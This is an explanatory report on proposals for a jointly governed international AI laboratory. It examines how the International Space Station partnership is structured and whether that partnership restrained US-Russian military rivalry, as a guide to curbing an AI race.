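# A joint international AI laboratory modelled on the International Space Station, and the risks of military competition

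## What is being proposed, and why compare it with a space station?

A joint international AI laboratory would be a research body that several governments fund and oversee together to build or study the most capable artificial intelligence. None exists yet. The most disputed version would have rival countries work together, above all the United States and China.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes the simplest version of the idea, in which Washington and Beijing jointly back the world's best AI lab. The argument for such a lab is that each government fears the other will reach a decisive level of AI first and turn it into military or economic dominance. Each therefore hurries, and has a reason to cut any safety work that would slow it down. If both owned the lab and received what it made, a breakthrough there would leave neither behind, and much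 of the reason to hurry would go away.

Official policy is far from this. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, told Fox News that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify". In the same week Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, spoke of a growing need for cooperation, which is friendlier but not a commitment.

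### What the laboratory would make

The laboratory would build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers make one. They choose a design for a neural network, which is a very large set of simple calculations linked together. They then train it by running enormous amounts of text, images and other data through it, while an algorithm gradually adjusts its internal numbers, called model weights, to improve its outputs. After some further tuning, the developer puts the model to use, often running many copies at once. Training and running a model both require compute, the processing power of specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres.

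The amounts have grown fast. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-2 had needed four years earlier, by the figures of Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. (The initials stand for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.)

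A shared AI laboratory has an awkward problem that a space station does not, which is that a partner could take home a copy of what was built. Making a model costs a fortune, but copying it costs almost nothing. Sastry and colleagues stress that governments can count and withhold chips because they are physical objects. A trained model is much easier to pass around. Miles Brundage writes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the weights are "just a list of numbers", and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model.

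Frontier models are also dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner fix them or help an attacker break in. Belfield reports that governments already worry that upcoming systems could make cyber-weapons, and even biological weapons, easier to create. It is hard to see how a laboratory could share such a model's useful capabilities with a rival while withholding the dangerous ones.

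Developers are aiming at two kinds of AI that would raise the stakes. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as matching the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. The same paper places superintelligence well beyond that, and says it may be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead defines superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which a system could in principle meet by a narrow margin. Governments that founded a laboratory to build superintelligence, or to avoid building it by accident, would have to agree on which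 definition they meant.

Nobody knows when either will arrive. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave an even chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have come down a good deal since; many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here. A race is tempting because AI could speed up AI research itself, with each generation helping to build a better one, so that a small lead becomes an enormous one. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. But fear that the other side will get there first can be enough to make a government race, even if it isn't sure that AI will improve so quickly.

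### The station and the people who bring it up

The International Space Station is a crewed laboratory in low Earth orbit. The space agencies of the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada run it together under a 1998 agreement. Assembly began in November of that year, and the station has been continuously crewed since November 2000. In his May 2026 essay *From Russia With Love*, the economist Stephen Roach traces its origins to a 1972 space agreement between Washington and Moscow and to the docking of an Apollo and a Soyuz craft three years later. After NASA retired its shuttle in 2011, American astronauts relied on Russian Soyuz rockets to reach the station until 2020. The partnership survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

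The space station appeals to people who worry about an AI race because the United States and Russia, after decades of aiming missiles at each other, built something expensive and difficult together. They kept it running even as most of the rest of their relationship deteriorated, and people worried about AI would like similar cooperation. China has never been a partner in the station, which somewhat weakens a comparison that is mostly about China.

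Roach takes the comparison furthest, although he is writing about US-China science in general. He lists AI with quantum computing and nuclear fusion as fields where projects are so large that sharing the cost makes sense. He thinks the station lasted because neither side could run it without the other, and he would like to see joint Chinese and American laboratories built on the same principle. His most concrete request is more modest. He wants a stronger version of the science agreement that Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed in 1979, which is not binding and needs renewing every five years. He says the text the two governments signed at the end of 2024 leaves out AI.

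Specialists in AI policy write much less about the station. Sastry and colleagues mention it alongside two other scientific megaprojects, CERN and ITER. CERN is the European physics laboratory founded in 1954, whose members pool money for particle accelerators that none of them could afford alone. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor funded jointly by the United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. All three projects have high fixed costs and have involved cooperation between geopolitical rivals. A very large AI computing cluster would also have high fixed costs, so perhaps rivals could cooperate on it too. Sastry and colleagues suggest that rivals might build trust by raising their contributions in step, with each free to withhold money if it had concerns.

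Seven months later Belfield also grouped CERN, ITER and the space station together, but rejected them as models for AI. He argues that they are mainly scientific and have no significant dual-use implications, whereas frontier AI is arguably a vital strategic asset, and the risk of espionage and model theft is very high. He calls a joint US-Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable" and proposes that the United States build with its allies instead, by analogy with the programme that produced the F-35 fighter.

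Brundage names the station in one sentence, with ITER and the satellite consortium Intelsat, as an interesting analogy. He calls his own proposal "CERN for AI", a label he says he slightly prefers to "Manhattan Project for AI", and doesn't compare it with the station. Belfield and Brundage both helped to write the Sastry paper, so these mentions should not count as three independent endorsements. Outside this group, the campaigners behind the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* also mention the station in passing, but they think a better model is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put the development of atomic energy and atomic weapons under an international body.

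The station comes up less often than CERN as a model for an AI laboratory, probably by a wide margin. "CERN for AI" has become the everyday name for the whole idea, and Sastry and colleagues cite seven earlier works for it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the precedents scholars draw on, including CERN, the UN's climate panel and the International Civil Aviation Organization, but not the station. People in power also use the CERN comparison. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he sometimes talks about an international equivalent of CERN for the last steps towards AGI. Reddel and Pataki write in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that members of Ursula von der Leyen's new team at the European Commission had the job of creating one.

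CERN is a popular model for such a laboratory, which is slightly odd if the aim is to calm a rivalry. Most of its members are friendly European states. Russia was only ever an observer, and CERN's council suspended that status in March 2022, according to Chatham House, the London think tank. The space station's partners kept working with Russia. ITER fits best on membership alone, since China, Russia and the United States all belong to it, but hardly anyone proposes an "ITER for AI".

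### Building, studying and inspecting

"CERN for AI" is also a confusing name, because people use it for bodies that would do quite different work.

A joint laboratory could train frontier models itself. Of the proposed bodies, only this kind could turn the technology that countries are racing to build into common property, but it would also require by far the most from its members. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* puts political feasibility first among its goals for such a project, followed by at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that the developers could slow down or stop for a few months at a time. It is also important that no single country ends up in control of superintelligence. A monopoly requires restrictions on all other developers, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that these would stay in force while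 a global project went ahead. The same paper warns that the coordination required is perhaps unprecedented, and that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member state, including its founders.

A laboratory that only studies safety would leave building frontier models to others. It might develop tests of how reliably models behave, tools for auditing them, or ways to understand and control them. Sastry and colleagues call this a "CERN for AI Safety", as distinct from a "CERN for Frontier AI". It is much easier to imagine rivals agreeing to the safety laboratory, because nobody has to give up a lead. But it would need access to the best models, which it wouldn't own. Chatham House expects that it would depend on companies for information they would rather keep to themselves, and that some researchers might not want to work somewhere that was always behind. It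 also wouldn't do much about the race directly, since two governments could fund it generously and keep racing, with better safety research available to both if they chose to use it.

An inspecting agency checks that others are keeping to agreed rules and need not build anything itself. Belfield sketches an International AI Agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. It would monitor whether states had proper safeguards on frontier training, and in time it would try out audits and inspections of data centres. A government worried about a rival could then learn that the rival was not secretly training a very large model. Belfield also gives the agency the task of promoting research and sharing benefits, so in practice an inspectorate and a laboratory may not be clearly separate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* surveys literature in which critics of the nuclear model object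 that AI moves faster than institutions respond, and that the world has no agreement about AI's dangers comparable to the one about nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima.

The station is a precedent for the first of these, something that partners build and operate together. It offers little guidance on inspection, because the partners never agreed, as part of the deal, to open their missile programmes to one another.

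### What an analogy is good for

A comparison like this can suggest a mechanism. Roach takes from the station the idea that partners who need each other every day find it hard to leave, and a designer can then look for something in AI that would make partners need each other in the same way. Other precedents suggest other mechanisms, so much of the argument depends on which one is chosen. The F-35 suggests a club with a leader. Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty* summarises an argument by Verity Harding, a researcher at DeepMind, who chose that treaty as her precedent. The treaty is about restraint, since its signatories agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit but did not agree to build anything.

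The International Space Station is a single case with favourable timing, so it cannot show that the mechanism will work again. President Kennedy proposed a joint lunar expedition to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in June 1961. According to ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race*, Khrushchev was receptive at first but then said that disarmament should come first. The two sides docked their spacecraft in 1975, during a thaw, but they began to assemble the station only seven years after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. One could fairly read this as evidence that states build things together once a rivalry has eased, which would not help Washington and Beijing much now. The years since 2014 are better evidence for the advocates, since they suggest that a project already in orbit can survive renewed hostility, but they don't show whether hostile states could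 start one.

AI may also be too unlike a space station for the comparison to work. A reader who replied beneath Roach's essay liked the analogy but pointed out that the station was a bounded engineering project, while AI is an industry, a military capability and a source of economic power. Unlike building a station, developing AI has no endpoint, as The Strategist's *Collaboration, not competition, should shape AI governance* observes of the space race comparison more generally. Even AGI, the nearest thing to a goal, has no settled definition. The members of a joint laboratory would therefore have to keep renewing their agreement as the models grew and leaving with a copy of them became more valuable.

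## How does the space station partnership work?

Each partner in the International Space Station owns the parts it supplied and applies its own law to them. The partners share the use of the station, the cost of running it and a procedure for making decisions. The United States has the final say on some of those decisions but not others.

The partnership's rules are based on the Intergovernmental Agreement, which fifteen governments signed in Washington on 29 January 1998. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) includes the text. In 1984, the United States had invited its "friends and allies" to join a space station, and it signed a first agreement with Europe, Japan and Canada in 1988. Russia accepted an invitation to join in December 1993, and the 1998 agreement replaced the allies' 1988 agreement.

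### Three layers of agreement

The partnership is governed by three layers of agreements, and a lower layer cannot override a higher one. The top layer is the Intergovernmental Agreement, in which governments settled matters such as ownership, liability and withdrawal. The second layer consists of four memoranda of understanding, which are more detailed deals that NASA made separately with the European, Russian and Canadian space agencies and with the Japanese government. The third consists of implementing arrangements for particular jobs and exchanges.

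Governments can therefore settle the sensitive questions once, while their agencies work out the engineering without going back to parliament every time. The eleven European governments act as one partner, so there are five partners in all. NASA is at the centre of the partnership because it is a party to all four memoranda. The other agencies have some protection, because if a memorandum contains rights that belong to an agency outside it, nobody can change those rights without that agency's written consent.

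Ratification was slow. The US Department of State's *Space Station* (1998) gives 27 March 2001 as the date the agreement came into force, more than two years after assembly began. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, gives June 2005 as the date for Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, and lists a British signature but no British ratification. To avoid waiting, the governments made a separate arrangement to apply the agreement provisionally from the day they signed it. A joint AI laboratory would need a similar arrangement, because AI changes a great deal in three years.

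### Ownership and law on board

Each partner owns the modules and other parts that it supplies, and enters them in the register of space objects that international law requires. It keeps jurisdiction over those parts, and over its own nationals wherever they are on the station. Supplying a part doesn't have to mean launching it. In NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998), the station's first piece counts as NASA's, although the Russian Space Agency was to launch it. (ESA is the European Space Agency.)

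These two kinds of jurisdiction are most likely to conflict in criminal cases. If an astronaut commits a crime on board, the astronaut's own country can prosecute. Another country can ask for talks if the crime endangered one of its nationals, or took place in or damaged one of its modules. That country may then prosecute if, within 90 days, the astronaut's government either agrees or fails to give an assurance that it will put the case to its own prosecutors.

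These rules allowed governments to take part without handing territory or citizens to an international body. No single authority owns the whole station. It is hard to see how partners could divide a trained AI model in the same way, because nobody could tell which weights came from which partner.

### Who decides when the partners disagree

The United States leads the station's overall management and is responsible for fitting the parts together and setting the overall safety requirements. The other partners manage their own programmes and modules. The governments called the arrangement a "genuine partnership", and they needed fairly elaborate rules to reconcile this with US leadership.

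The Multilateral Coordination Board is the main body for running the station. It has a member from each partner and a chair from NASA. NASA and ESA agreed in a memorandum that the board should make all its decisions by consensus. If it can't reach consensus in the time available, the chair may decide alone. But a partner that objects can ask for consultations, and it need not apply the decision to its own modules until they finish. The chair cannot settle mainly political questions or take away rights that the memorandum specifically grants.

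If the agencies disagreed over a maintenance procedure and ran out of time to reach agreement, NASA could choose one, but Europe could refuse to follow it in the European laboratory while the two sides talked. The chair's casting vote would not apply to a dispute about excluding Russian astronauts because of a war.

Consultations start with officials, then move up to the heads of the agencies and then to governments. The governments can use mediation or arbitration only if those concerned agree, and no court can impose a decision. A separate panel with a rotating chair handles crew matters and decides only by consensus. For emergencies in orbit, NASA and ESA accepted that NASA would make the necessary safety decisions if there was no time to consult or agree, following procedures settled in advance.

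These arrangements deal with a practical difficulty. When a crewed spacecraft has a fault, somebody has to be able to decide what to do, but few governments would join if another could overrule them on foreign policy.

### How the partners divide the station's use

A partner earns the right to use the station by supplying part of it. Some partners supply laboratories, where researchers can install experiments. Some supply infrastructure that the laboratories depend on, such as solar panels or robotic arms, and get a share of other partners' laboratories in return.

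Russia is mostly outside this exchange and keeps all its own laboratory space and, apart from agreed transfers, all the power and other resources its modules produce. The other four partners divide the rest by fixed percentages. The table applies the shares NASA and ESA set down in 1998 to two examples: 1,000 hours of crew time left for research after maintenance, and the four places these partners would fill in a planned crew of seven.

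| Partner | Share of power and research time | Hours out of 1,000 | Places out of four, on average | Laboratory space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 76.6% | 766 | 3.06 | 97.7% of its own, 46.7% of Europe's and of Japan's |
| Japan | 12.8% | 128 | 0.51 | 51% of its own |
| Europe | 8.3% | 83 | 0.33 | 51% of its own |
| Canada | 2.3% | 23 | 0.09 | 2.3% of NASA's, Europe's and Japan's |

Because the partners' shares included fractions of a crew place, they agreed to even out the places over time. On these figures, Europe would fill one place in roughly every third crew, Japan one in every second, and Canada one in every eleventh. Russia would have the remaining three places in each crew. For the early years, when the crew was only three, the plan was for NASA and the Russian agency each to have half the time left for research after maintenance, until the other partners' allocations began.

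Europe keeps 51% of its laboratory, while NASA has 46.7% and Canada has 2.3%. Japan's laboratory is divided the same way, with Japan keeping 51%. Canada supplied robotic equipment but no laboratory, so it gets a small share of everyone else's. Although Europe keeps most of its own laboratory, it gets only 8.3% of the shared power and research time. If it runs short, it can buy more from another partner or trade something for it.

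Because the shares are fixed, the partners do not have to argue each year about what each of them deserves. The decimal places in those shares probably do not mean much, however.

The laboratory shares also reflect NASA's management of the whole programme, which nobody can measure precisely.

All the partners must agree before a country outside the partnership can use a laboratory on the station. A Chinese experiment in the Japanese module, for example, would need American and Russian consent. This stops one partner from bringing in a state that another regards as a threat.

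### Paying in goods and services

The partners agreed to keep payments between them to a minimum and barter where they could, as Europe did for its 8.3% share.

Europe gives up 49% of its laboratory in exchange for the power and services that NASA and Canada provide. It also takes on 8.3% of the running costs that the four non-Russian partners share, which include control centres, supplies and transport for the crew. NASA and ESA agreed that Europe could cover this share by doing work of equal value, such as flying cargo to the station, providing staff or relaying communications. If the shared costs came to a hypothetical €1 billion in a year, Europe would owe €83 million. If its cargo flights and staff were worth €70 million, it would still owe €13 million, which NASA would not have to cover.

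Europe also had to arrange the launch of its laboratory on the American space shuttle. Instead of paying in cash, it agreed to provide two of the station's connecting modules, Node 2 and Node 3, along with laboratory equipment and other goods and services. NASA would otherwise have had to supply both modules.

Barter lets a government spend money on its own engineers and companies, which is presumably much easier to defend at home than asking its parliament to send the money to a foreign space agency.

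Each partner's financial obligations depend on its normal budget process and on the money being available. When France signed, it declared that its part of the common running costs could not exceed what its national budget procedure allowed, according to the record in Verdragenbank. If a partner fails to do its share, the others meet to discuss what to do and might reduce its right to use the station, but there is no automatic fine. These terms made it easier for governments to sign up to a project that would outlast many budgets, but they left some uncertainty about whether each partner would contribute its share.

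### Accidents and inventions

Each government waives its claims against the other partners, their contractors and their employees for damage caused by station work, and must require its own contractors to do the same. If a European cargo craft hit the Japanese laboratory, Japan would have to pay for the repairs. The waiver does not cover deliberate misconduct or disputes over intellectual property, and injured people and their families can still sue. Without such a rule, a partner with a small budget might not risk bringing a spacecraft near another partner's expensive module.

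The waiver applies only between participants. If debris from the station hurt people on the ground in another country, the 1972 convention on damage by space objects would still apply. A waiver among members of an AI laboratory would have the same limit. If someone used a leaked model to attack a hospital's computers, the waiver would not settle the hospital's claim, because the hospital would not be a member.

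For inventions, the partners treat each module as the territory of the country that registered it, because it would otherwise be unclear whose patent law applied in orbit. If an American astronaut invents something in the Japanese laboratory, patent law treats the work as having happened in Japan. For the European laboratory, any of the European partner states may treat the work as having happened on its own territory.

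A partner that owns a module does not own the results that other people produce inside it. A government also can't use its secrecy laws to stop a foreign inventor in one of its modules from applying for a patent in another partner state, provided that state can keep sensitive applications secret. Researchers would otherwise have had good reason to avoid other countries' modules.

### Keeping secrets while working together

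Partners need to exchange a good deal of technical information so that their modules fit together safely. But much of the knowledge used to build rockets and spacecraft is also useful for missiles, and governments have export-control laws to keep it from rivals.

The partners have different rules for sharing information about how parts connect and about how each partner makes them. An engineer joining two modules needs to know the shape of the connection and the voltage of the power supply, and agencies normally share this information without special restrictions. They can also share detailed designs, manufacturing methods and software if the work requires it, but the agency that provides them may mark them as sensitive. The receiving agency can then use them only for the station, and needs written permission to pass them to anyone except its contractors. Agencies share classified information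 only if both sides agree.

Partners have to exchange information only if both sides consider it necessary, and no government has to send anything that would break its own laws. The United States could therefore refuse a Russian request on export-control grounds without violating the agreement. Partners can also keep their experimental data confidential when it passes through another partner's communications network, except for data needed for safe operation.

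These rules let rivals build together without opening their missile industries to each other. But they depend on each government to control its own agencies and contractors, and the agreement has no inspectors to check what happens to a drawing after it crosses a border.

### How a partner leaves

Any government can withdraw by giving at least a year's written notice. The partners then try to agree on terms that would keep the station going. If a single European country leaves, Europe's collective obligations stay the same. A government that leaves is still bound by its promises about liability and protected data unless the partners agree otherwise, so withdrawing does not free it to pass on marked designs.

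Canada accepted stricter terms for leaving than the other partners. If it withdraws, it must make sure the United States can keep using the Canadian robotic equipment, and hand over the drawings, software, spare parts and tools that this requires. The two governments would negotiate compensation for any equipment transferred. The agreement has no matching clause for Russia, even though it describes the American and Russian parts together as the foundation of the station.

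A government can always leave by giving a year's notice, which makes joining less risky and gives the remaining partners some time to prepare. But a year may not be enough to replace a major partner's contribution.

### What the agreement leaves alone

The partners committed themselves to a civil station for peaceful purposes, though each decides what counts as peaceful in its own modules. This commitment covers only the station. Article 2 of the Intergovernmental Agreement expressly leaves the partners' rights and obligations in unrelated space activities unchanged, and no other article deals with missiles, military satellites or defence budgets. A partner could double its nuclear arsenal or launch a new fleet of spy satellites without breaking the agreement. Other treaties might restrict it, including the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, but those applied before the station existed.

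The text also supports the idea that the partners share hardware more than secrets. They connect their modules and trade the use of them, but each still owns its property and keeps most of its technical knowledge to itself. That division would be harder to maintain in an AI laboratory, since any partner could take home a copy of the model weights.

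## Did the station restrain military rivalry?

The United States and Russia kept the International Space Station running through the worst years in their relations since the Cold War. Over the same period they gave up most of the treaties that had limited their weapons. So the station has outlasted a conflict, but advocates of a joint AI laboratory want the laboratory to prevent a race, which is harder, and the station's history is much weaker evidence that it could.

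### Kennedy's offers

President Kennedy kept proposing cooperation in space while he was trying to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. In his inaugural address, five months before his offer in Vienna, he suggested that the two countries explore the stars together. Khrushchev reportedly changed his mind twice in Vienna before insisting on disarmament first (Smithsonian Magazine, 2025). Kennedy then made smaller proposals in a March 1962 letter, including a weather satellite system, a radio tracking station and a satellite to map the Earth's magnetic field (ZNetwork).

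Kennedy made the lunar offer publicly at the United Nations in September 1963, eleven months after the Cuban missile crisis and a few weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. According to another Smithsonian Magazine article, advisers had told him that a joint programme would let him relax his deadline of landing by the end of the decade. The offer was the closest the space race came to the bargain that people now propose for AI, in which neither side has to hurry because neither is about to lose.

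Khrushchev turned the offer down because he worried that a joint expedition would reveal too much about Soviet defence systems. The offer also annoyed some of Kennedy's supporters in Congress, as The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* recounts. Kennedy still told NASA to work up proposals, but the idea was dropped after he was killed that November. Khrushchev's son Sergei said in 1997 that his father had changed his mind by early November, because he expected to gain more from a close look at American technology than he would lose by exposing Soviet missiles. Sergei was recalling events from 34 years earlier, and the motive he described would hardly have reassured Congress.

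### A docking during détente

The idea of cooperating in space came back only after the United States had won the race to the Moon. The 1972 agreement and the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz docking were part of President Nixon's policy of détente. NASA later paid two scholars at George Washington University to assess what cooperation with Russia had achieved, and their report, *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001), includes a history of the earlier attempts.

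Officials hoped this would lead to much more. In 1977 NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to study flights by the American shuttle to a Soviet Salyut station, and to consider an international space platform. President Carter did not carry out the agreement, because of Soviet human rights abuses and then the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. President Reagan let the underlying space agreement lapse in 1982. The two governments negotiated a new one in 1987, which listed sixteen areas for cooperation but left out human space flight.

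Cooperation in these years followed politics, starting when both governments wanted better relations and stopping when they no longer did. The meeting of two crews in orbit did not prevent the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and there was little reason to expect that it would.

### The Pentagon and "peaceful purposes"

The station began as a project for one side of the Cold War. Reagan's officials had rejected inviting the Soviet Union before he invited America's allies in January 1984. *Together in Orbit* (Logsdon, 1998) describes American space cooperation as partly propaganda, in the neutral sense of spreading a message. Sharing space exploration with other countries was meant to show that the United States was an open society and fit to lead.

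The Defense Department at first told Congress that it had no use for a station, but by December 1986 it was less sure. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Use Space Station for 'Star Wars'* quoted an official who suggested that defence and intelligence agencies might find a use for the station over thirty years or more. NASA's negotiators had already told the partners that the Pentagon was a potential user, while the draft agreements limited the station to peaceful purposes. The American Institute of Physics reported in 1987 that negotiators had "carefully finessed" the question of military use in earlier talks.

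Negotiators could get around the question of military use because "peaceful" has two meanings in space law. The United States has long taken it to mean "non-aggressive", which leaves room for military research. Other governments have often taken it to mean "non-military". The talks with Europe stalled once Washington openly claimed a right to do military research on board. Marsh reported in *U.S., Europe Still Far Apart After Talks on Space Station* that Jean Arets, who ran international programmes at the European Space Agency, complained of "no evolution in the U.S. position".

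In February 1987 the State Department assured the partners that the station was for peaceful purposes. The Los Angeles Times' *Platform Will Be Used Peacefully, U.S. Promises Its Partners in Space* cited a source close to the talks who said that the Pentagon's research options on the American modules still had to be preserved. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, wrote to the secretary of state that the United States must be "prepared to go forward alone" if the partners insisted on barring military activities or on an equal say in operations. He was therefore willing to lose their planned contributions, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) put at $2 billion from Europe, $1 billion from Japan and $800 million from Canada.

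The governments settled the dispute in 1988 by letting each partner judge what counted as peaceful in its own modules. The Pentagon has since flown experiments on the station, but the station has never been an important military asset. Even so, the United States refused to give up the option of military use to please its closest allies. It would have far more to protect in a laboratory that built frontier models with China.

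### Why the United States invited Russia

The station served security policy most plainly when Russia joined in 1993. The Soviet collapse had cut off most of the orders that Russian rocket builders depended on, and American officials feared that engineers would sell their skills to governments such as Iran's or Iraq's. Paying them to build a civilian station might keep them at home. The Clinton administration also wanted a dramatic way to show support for President Yeltsin and to tie Russia's military and industrial elites to the West.

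The station also needed political and financial help. In June 1993 it survived a vote in the House of Representatives by 216 to 215. A year later, after Russia had joined, it won by more than 100 votes. Russian space officials had told NASA that merging the two countries' plans could save billions of dollars.

One obstacle was a contract under which Glavkosmos, a Russian space trading company, had agreed to sell India's space agency two rocket engines that burn extremely cold fuel, along with the technology to make more. The United States considered the sale a breach of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among mostly Western states to limit exports that could help others build missiles. Russia was not a member, and replied that such specialised engines were hard to turn into weapons. The United States had imposed sanctions on both buyer and seller in 1992, and now threatened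 wider ones that would have kept Russia from launching satellites commercially.

Russia gave way on 15 July 1993, agreeing to deliver the engines without the technology and to follow the regime's rules. The next day NASA signed a contract with the Russian Space Agency to study a larger Russian role in the station. In September the two governments signed agreements on missile exports, satellite launches and human space flight at the same time, and the United States promised Russia $400 million for its part in the first stages. Squassoni and Smith (2005) put the potential value of the Indian deal at the same amount in *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station*, a briefing for Congress. Russia formally joined the regime in 1995.

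This is the best evidence that the station restrained anything to do with weapons. Russia made a specific concession within months, and the offer of a place on the station helped bring it about. But Russia was also under threat of sanctions and had been offered access to the launch market, and it made the concession before it became a partner. The concession delayed India but didn't stop it from successfully flying its own cold-fuel engine in 2014.

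Russia was also unusually weak. Leon Fuerth, who helped plan the invitation to Russia, called the arrangement a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble". American money could buy a lot of influence over Russia in 1993, but would buy very little over China now.

### Did the jobs keep missile skills at home?

In December 2000, Logsdon and Millar tried to find out whether the policy had worked by asking ten specialists on Russia and security to write papers and discuss them for a day. Most thought that space cooperation had made Russian companies more careful. The Russian Space Agency had set up an export control department and turned down a proposed contract with Taiwan. One participant said that hardly any of the station's major Russian contractors had been publicly implicated in serious violations, and another thought that companies without Western work had often looked for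 riskier customers.

One sceptic in the discussion thought the station's effect on missile exports was hardly significant. The station could employ only a small part of Russia's rocket community, and the basic technology of ballistic missiles was fifty years old and widely available. Others worried that Western money was keeping military skills alive. The editors summed up the discussion with a rule of thumb: "The broader the context, the less the impact." Nearly everyone saw a significant effect inside the Russian space sector, but most saw far less effect on Russian policy as a whole.

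These were informed opinions. Logsdon and Millar acknowledged that nobody had seriously tried to measure the effect directly. NASA paid for the exercise but gave the editors full independence. One of the ten participants had helped design the 1993 policy while working at the White House.

The evidence before Congress looked worse. Reports surfaced in 1996 that Russian organisations were helping Iran with missile guidance, engines and materials. A commission on missile threats concluded in 1998 that Russian help had "greatly accelerated" Iran's programme. The United States sanctioned seven Russian organisations that year and three more in January 1999. The chairman of the House science committee said that some of the offenders belonged to the Russian Space Agency, which had by then received a large share of NASA's roughly $800 million in station payments. This does not prove that the station's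 own engineers were involved, because the agency oversaw more than a hundred facilities and some could have sold to Iran while others did not.

In 2000, Congress responded by unanimously passing the Iran Nonproliferation Act. The act banned most station payments to Russia unless the president determined that Russia was working to stop such transfers and that its space agency had made none for at least a year. No president made that determination. In 2005, when NASA would soon have to buy seats on Russian spacecraft, Congress changed the law to let the payments resume, even though the CIA had reported that Russian organisations were still supplying missile technology to Iran in 2003. The station was supposed to give the United States influence over Russian missile exports, but in this case it did nearly the opposite, because the United States needed Russia too much to keep the payment ban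 in place.

Some evidence supports the other side. Squassoni and Smith reported that Russia had tightened its export laws, which a State Department official credited partly to cooperation with the United States. They also reported that Iran's Shahab-3 missile had advanced more slowly than analysts feared in 1998. But Russia might have improved its laws anyway, and the missile's progress could have been slow for other reasons.

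The best data on whether Western money kept scientists from leaving come from a different set of programmes. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, but Russian grants made no such difference. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a talk by Ball, half the sample had received Western grants, and people who had done weapons research were no more or less willing to go than the rest.

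This gives some support to the theory behind Russia's invitation. However, the scientists were describing what they might do, and those who won grants may already have differed from the others. They were also not rocket engineers on station contracts. A scientist could also spread dangerous skills without emigrating, by teaching foreign students in Russia, and a job on the station would not have prevented that. Parrish and Robinson (2000) pointed out that Russian institutions were training foreign specialists at home. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on grounds of national security.

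### From Crimea to Ukraine

One of the specialists at the workshop in 2000 predicted that "when the going gets tough, the influence of particular programs will be minimal." The prediction has held up well. While the station was in orbit, the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and from the one banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Russia suspended its participation in the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons in 2023.

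When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but made an exception for the station. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister under American sanctions, suggested that the Americans try reaching the station by trampoline, but the two countries continued to fly there together.

In November 2021 Russia tested a weapon by destroying one of its own old satellites with a missile. The test left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, and the seven people on the station, two of them Russian cosmonauts, had to shelter in their spacecraft in case any debris hit the station. Sharing a station with its rival evidently did not restrain Russia much, since it carried out a weapons test that endangered its own crew.

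Russia invaded Ukraine three months later. Rogozin, who by then ran the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, responded to new sanctions by asking who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall on the United States or Europe. In July 2022, Roscosmos published photographs of its cosmonauts on board with the flags of two Russian-backed regions of Ukraine, and NASA rebuked it. The agencies still signed a deal later that month to carry each other's crew members. Less than two weeks later, Rogozin's successor told President Putin that Russia would leave the station after 2024.

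Roach argues that mission staff and crews came to share an identity as "the ISS team" and that their daily work was free of national bias. That may fairly describe how they treat one another, but cosmonauts still displayed flags connected with the war in Ukraine aboard the station.

Russia did not leave after 2024. The crew exchange is a good example of how the partnership survives. Russians fly on the American Crew Dragon and Americans on the Russian Soyuz, so that if one side's spacecraft cannot fly, each half of the station should still have someone on board who can run it. The two agencies have extended the arrangement four times, most recently to 2030, according to Kommersant's *«Роскосмос» и NASA в четвертый раз продлили перекрестные полеты на МКС*. Dmitry Bakanov, the current head of Roscosmos, said that relations over the station, at least, had not broken down.

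### The partnership in late 2026

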